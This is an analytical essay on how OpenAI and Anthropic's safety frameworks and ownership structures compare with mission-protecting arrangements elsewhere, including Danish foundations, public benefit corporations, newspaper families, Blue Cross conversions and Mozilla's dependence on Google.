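If a company can be fined for breaking its published safety policy, its lawyers have a reason to write one that is hard to break. OpenAI's two frameworks suggest that this is already happening. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain called it "watered-down". The main differences between the two frameworks are as follows.

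| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Those released and those used internally | Mostly those released |
| A model at the highest risk level | OpenAI stops further development | No explicit rule to stop development; OpenAI doesn't release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
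| Risks covered | Biological and chemical, hacking, AI that improves itself | Also nuclear and radiological, manipulation, and loss of control |
| SB 53 penalties for not following it | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |

OpenAI is therefore most exposed to penalties for breaking the less demanding document. It had a recent reason to consider that risk, because critics had claimed earlier in 2026 that its release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety law. Anthropic similarly meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which leaves the RSP voluntary.

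OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the basis of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires (OpenAI (2026)). A company could reasonably want one document for regulators and another that its researchers can revise quickly. If lawmakers attached penalties to every published safety policy, some companies would probably publish less. OpenAI seems comfortable with SB 53. In June it proposed that Congress write that law and similar state laws into a federal one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

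The voluntary documents still carry some legal risk. SB 53 also forbids false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and Bonta's November lawsuit against OpenAI uses older consumer law to challenge the company's statements about its safeguards.

The second framework is also broader in one respect, apparently because of the law. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in 2025. A year later, it added harmful manipulation to the framework, which the EU's code lists as a risk that developers must address. The approach is still "exploratory", with no defined risk levels, and OpenAI expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. But a regulator that specifies which risks a framework must cover can stop a company from leaving one out.

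## The record of mission-protecting ownership outside AI

Anthropic set up its trust and published its safety framework in 2023, so it is too early to know whether either can last for decades. Other industries have a longer record. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer for about a century and a half, while other organizations have sold or traded away a purpose their founders meant to be permanent. Few of these cases involved safety, but many involved an investor who would have made more money without the founders' purpose.

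### Buying out a scruple

In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to lose their social commitments over time. Shareholders may care about the harm a company does, but only as far as they feel responsible for it, and someone who owns a few shares out of millions hardly feels responsible. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic.

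Suppose a company has 10 million shares, each worth $100 while the company avoids a profitable but harmful line of business. If it entered that business, each share would be worth $130. A bidder offers $115 a share to anyone who will sell, and plans to buy the remaining shares later at the same price.

One shareholder dislikes the plan so much that she would give up $40 a share to stop it if the decision were hers alone. But she thinks her refusal has only a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, so the harm she feels responsible for comes to less than a cent a share. If she sees a 10% chance that the bid will fail anyway, she sells, because refusing would carry a 10% chance of leaving her with a $100 share instead of $115, an average loss of $1.50 a share.

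If all the shareholders reason this way, together they collect an extra $150 million but allow something they would have paid $400 million to prevent. The bidder also makes $150 million. Directors who expect such a bid may abandon the ethical commitment themselves, which leaves the bidder nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe the law requires them to maximize the share price, so a company can abandon such commitments even without a bidder.

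Whether the sale goes through depends on who holds the votes.

| Ownership | Who could refuse the $115 | How the scruple could still be lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary company with many small shareholders | The directors, for a while | Shareholders replace the directors |
| PBC with one vote per share | The directors, who may weigh the purpose against the price | A buyer wins a majority of votes, replaces the directors and ends the PBC status |
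| PBC that needs a two-thirds vote to end its status | The directors, while holders of just over a third of the votes can protect the status | A buyer keeps the status and neglects the purpose |
| Founder with most of the votes | The founder | The founder sells, dies or has a change of heart |
| Foundation with most of the votes | The foundation's board | The board wants the money, or never shared the scruple |

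### Companies that foundations own

An entrepreneur who wants a company to outlive its founding family can give the shares to a foundation. The gift is irrevocable, and the foundation can't be sold because it has no owner. Its board appoints the company's directors, usually in cooperation with other investors, and spends the dividends on research, art or other causes. According to *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018), most of these foundations aim both to preserve the company and to support charity.

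Foundations control about 1,000 active companies in Denmark, and those companies produce 13% of the country's value added, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*. Foundation ownership is rare in the United States, partly because American law imposes heavy penalties on many foundations that control a business.

Most foundation boards choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter object to OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements because self-appointed people can decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. Denmark deals with part of this problem through a government agency, the Foundation Authority. It can't overrule business decisions, but it must approve changes to a foundation's charter. It can also replace a board that breaks the rules, though Thomsen notes that it rarely does. Anthropic's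 trust has no comparable public supervisor.

Even a foundation can decide to sell the company it controls. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate maker, put the company up for sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, worried about jobs in the town of Hershey, went to court, and a judge halted the process. The trust had always had the votes to refuse a buyer, but it turned down Wrigley's $12.5 billion offer only after the attorney general intervened.

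### Do foundation-owned companies last?

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with tens of thousands of others from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of surviving past 40 years, compared with 10% for other firms.

The comparison is biased in favor of foundations because a founder typically sets one up when the company is about 30 years old, so firms that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. But the gap remains among firms that reached age 30. About 80% of the ordinary ones were gone by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

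Foundation-owned firms also borrowed less. Equity financed 52% of their assets on average, against 42% at other firms. After adjusting for size, profitability and industry, Thomsen and colleagues put the difference at 11 percentage points. The difference shrank to 6 points when they were compared with family-owned firms, and they were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having a committed owner of any kind. Low debt helps a company keep an expensive promise, because the company has fewer lenders to satisfy in a bad year.

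The evidence on profits is mixed. One study in Thomsen's review covered all Danish foundation-owned companies from 2000 to 2012 and found that they earned a lower return on assets overall, though the large ones did better than other large firms. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) used a main sample of 296 listed companies from around the world, with data from 2001 to 2020. The 97 owned by foundations had higher returns and market valuations than similar companies with other owners.

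These results don't show that foundation ownership makes a company last longer or earn more. Founders choose this form, and those who do may already run cautious, profitable companies that need little outside capital. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge this. Their funders include several foundations that own companies, among them the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations, and Thomsen wrote or co-wrote most of this research.

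A company can also survive for a century without keeping a promise that costs it money. The same pair's *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) provides the closest evidence on whether foundation-owned firms keep such promises. It found that listed foundation-owned firms scored higher on environmental and social measures and kept up those activities during the 2008 financial crisis. The scores cover many activities, some of them cheap, so they only mildly support the idea that foundations protect costly commitments.

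### The foundation's intervention at Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds more than 70% of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, with roughly a quarter of the shares, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Forces Board Overhaul, Proposes Ex-CEO as Interim Chair*. If a foundation held that share of the votes in the two-price example, the bidder would not gain control even if every other shareholder accepted the $115.

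In 2025 the foundation used its votes against Novo Nordisk's board. The company's share price had fallen over the year, and it was trying to revive Wegovy's sales. The board wanted to add a few directors and otherwise keep its membership stable, while the foundation wanted a larger change. Pharmaceutical Executive (2025) reports that the outgoing chair, Helge Lund, said the board had called a shareholders' meeting after considering the foundation's majority of the votes.

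Novo Nordisk (2025) announced the result on November 14, less than four weeks after the dispute became public. Seven of the twelve directors stepped down, including Lund. Lars Rebien Sørensen became chair of the company while also chairing the foundation. He had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, and Deccan Herald listed him as not independent.

The foundation's aim was commercial. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reported that it wanted to speed up the company's restructuring and restore momentum. That aim fits a foundation's duty to preserve its company, and it fits the earlier Danish data, in which managers were more likely to leave after a loss if a foundation owned the firm. A foundation with the same votes could presumably have replaced the board for neglecting patients' safety, but its control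 protects only the purposes in its charter that its directors choose to pursue.

The intervention also succeeded far more easily than the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. The foundation had a majority of the votes and an experienced replacement ready. It was asking for better business results, so investors and staff had less reason to resist than if it had asked them to give up profit.

### Public benefit corporations and their investors

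Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, examined the charters of all 19 operating PBCs that had been listed on a stock market by the end of 2023. Under Delaware's standard rules, a company can end its PBC status if the board proposes it and holders of a simple majority of the shares agree. A PBC that gives up a lot of profit is therefore an obvious takeover target, because a buyer can acquire control, end the PBC status, stop spending on the public purpose and sell the company at a higher price.

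A charter can require a larger majority, but only four of the 19 charters did. Thirteen of the other 15 required a supermajority to change some other part of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a rule. Nine had shares with unequal votes. PBCs with more experienced law firms were more likely to have protections, and Dammann suggests that inexperience explains some of the gaps.

Investors have not generally objected to companies becoming public benefit corporations (PBCs). When the software company Veeva became one in 2021, more than 99% of the shareholder vote was in favor, according to The National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*. Delaware had made it easier to become a PBC the year before, but Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021) point out in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation* that it had also made it easier to stop being one.

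Allbirds, a shoe company, gave up its public benefit corporation status in 2026, renamed itself Smartbird and moved into AI infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable. Its charter had named environmental conservation as its public benefit. After sustained losses, it had agreed to sell its shoe business and raise money for computing infrastructure. Allbirds (2026) reported 26,898,660 votes for the charter amendment and 28,038 against, or 99.9% in favor.

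The business that carried Allbirds' environmental purpose had failed, and Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) gives the sale of that business as the reason for ending the status. This was therefore not a case of a hostile buyer making a healthy company drop its purpose. Still, neither the legal form nor the extra votes that Allbirds' founders and early investors had when it went public carried the purpose over into the new business.

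### Etsy's certificate

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, lost a weaker kind of protection, the B Corp certification it had held since 2012. B Lab, a nonprofit, certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards. The certification is often confused with PBC status. It covers a company's record when B Lab assesses it and, unlike PBC status, which is a legal form, places no legal duty on directors.

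Etsy was an ordinary Delaware corporation when it went public in 2015. B Lab's rules required it to become a public benefit corporation by the end of 2017 to stay certified. The law at the time required holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve the change.

In May 2017 an activist investor with about 2% of Etsy's stock publicly criticized its spending. Etsy replaced its chief executive the same day and cut about a fifth of its staff over the following weeks. In November the new chief executive said Etsy would not become a public benefit corporation, and the company lost its B Corp certification.

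Investor pressure contributed indirectly to Etsy giving up its certificate. The activist had mainly complained about costs and growth, but the pressure led to new managers who were unwilling to take on the legal duty that came with the certificate. Etsy could have adopted that duty before it went public, when it had fewer shareholders to persuade.

### When founders and families hold the votes

Most research on founder control is about whether outside shareholders make money. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with unequal voting rights beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with equal voting rights trailed by 2.4 points. The advantage may not last, since Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with unequal voting rights start with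 higher valuations than similar companies but tend to lose that premium over the following years.

These figures suggest that investors will pay for shares with little power, at least at first. They don't show whether founders use their votes to protect a mission. Newspapers are a better test, because owners have often said they put independent journalism ahead of profit.

The Bancroft family held about 64% of the votes at Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal. In 2007 Rupert Murdoch offered $60 a share when the stock was trading at about $36. Many of the Bancrofts feared for the paper's independence, and the family at first turned him down, but within a few months enough of them agreed to sell. Murdoch promised to respect editorial independence and accepted a committee to protect it. The Journal's top editor resigned a few months after the sale, and the committee complained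 that it had not been consulted.

The Ochs-Sulzberger family kept control of The New York Times despite similar pressure. Investors campaigned against the family's special voting shares, and in 2008 two hedge funds won seats on the board, but the family still elected most of the directors. It refused to sell even after the company stopped paying a dividend and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim at about 14% interest.

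Both families had enough votes to block a sale, so the difference was whether they wanted to. The Bancrofts were a large, scattered family with little role in running Dow Jones, while a Sulzberger was publisher of the Times. Google's founders also held a majority of the votes at its parent company when it dropped its pledge on AI weapons in 2025. Their majority made it nearly impossible for investors to force the change, but it didn't prevent Google from making the change itself.

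### What regulators saved from the health insurers

Nonprofits can lose their purpose through a conversion that regulators approve. Blue Cross plans began as nonprofit insurers that helped ordinary Americans pay for hospital care. In 1994 their national association let members become for-profit companies, and plans in more than ten states eventually did.

Blue Cross of California had moved most of its business into a for-profit company, WellPoint. Consumer groups argued that the public was entitled to the value the nonprofit had built up with the help of tax exemptions. State regulators eventually agreed, and the 1996 conversion created two health foundations with more than $3 billion between them.

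The foundations still make grants for health care, but the insurer lost its charitable purpose. In a 2019 study of Blue Cross and Blue Shield conversions in 11 states, the economist Leemore Dafny found that premiums rose by about 13% in markets where the converted insurer had held a large share, with no such general increase elsewhere. People who paid the higher premiums could not count on getting the money back through a foundation's grants.

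OpenAI's abandoned plan of December 2024 was much the same. In 2025 the attorneys general got more from OpenAI than California's regulators had from Blue Cross, because the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business as well as receiving shares.

A regulator can also block a conversion. In 2003 Maryland's insurance commissioner rejected a plan by CareFirst, another Blue Cross insurer, to become a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for more than $1 billion. He found that the price was too low and that the deal was not in the public interest. CareFirst remained a nonprofit with its original purpose, but blocking a conversion doesn't bring an insurer new money or ensure that its managers pursue that purpose well.

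### Pressure from people who can't vote

Hart and Zingales mostly worried about shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have reduced shareholders' power but left themselves exposed to "superstakeholders", people and companies with a large stake in future profits and another source of power. These include employees who own stock, and technology companies that supply both money and computers. Roberto Tallarita, who first applied the theory to AI companies, thought a watertight design might be possible but had not yet seen one, according to Board Agenda.

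Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a similar problem because it depends on one customer, Google. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns the company outright, so no investor can buy control or demand dividends. But Google pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025 Mozilla's chief financial officer told a federal court that Firefox brought in about 90% of the company's revenue and that about 85% of this came from Google. Google therefore supplied roughly three-quarters of the company's revenue.

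He was testifying in the U.S. government's case against Google's search monopoly. The government wanted to ban Google's payments for default placement, and he warned that a ban could force deep cuts at Mozilla. Mozilla, which is committed to an open internet, was therefore defending payments that the judge had found helped Google maintain an illegal monopoly. That September the judge let Google continue paying for default placement, but not through exclusive contracts.

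Mozilla has nonetheless acted against Google's interests. Since 2019 Firefox has blocked many tracking cookies by default, which works against the kind of advertising Google sells, yet Google renewed the deal the following year. Mozilla also replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in the United States in 2014, then switched back in 2017. Mozilla can resist Google more easily when another search company would pay a similar amount. In 2025 its finance chief doubted that Microsoft's Bing would do so if Google could no longer bid.
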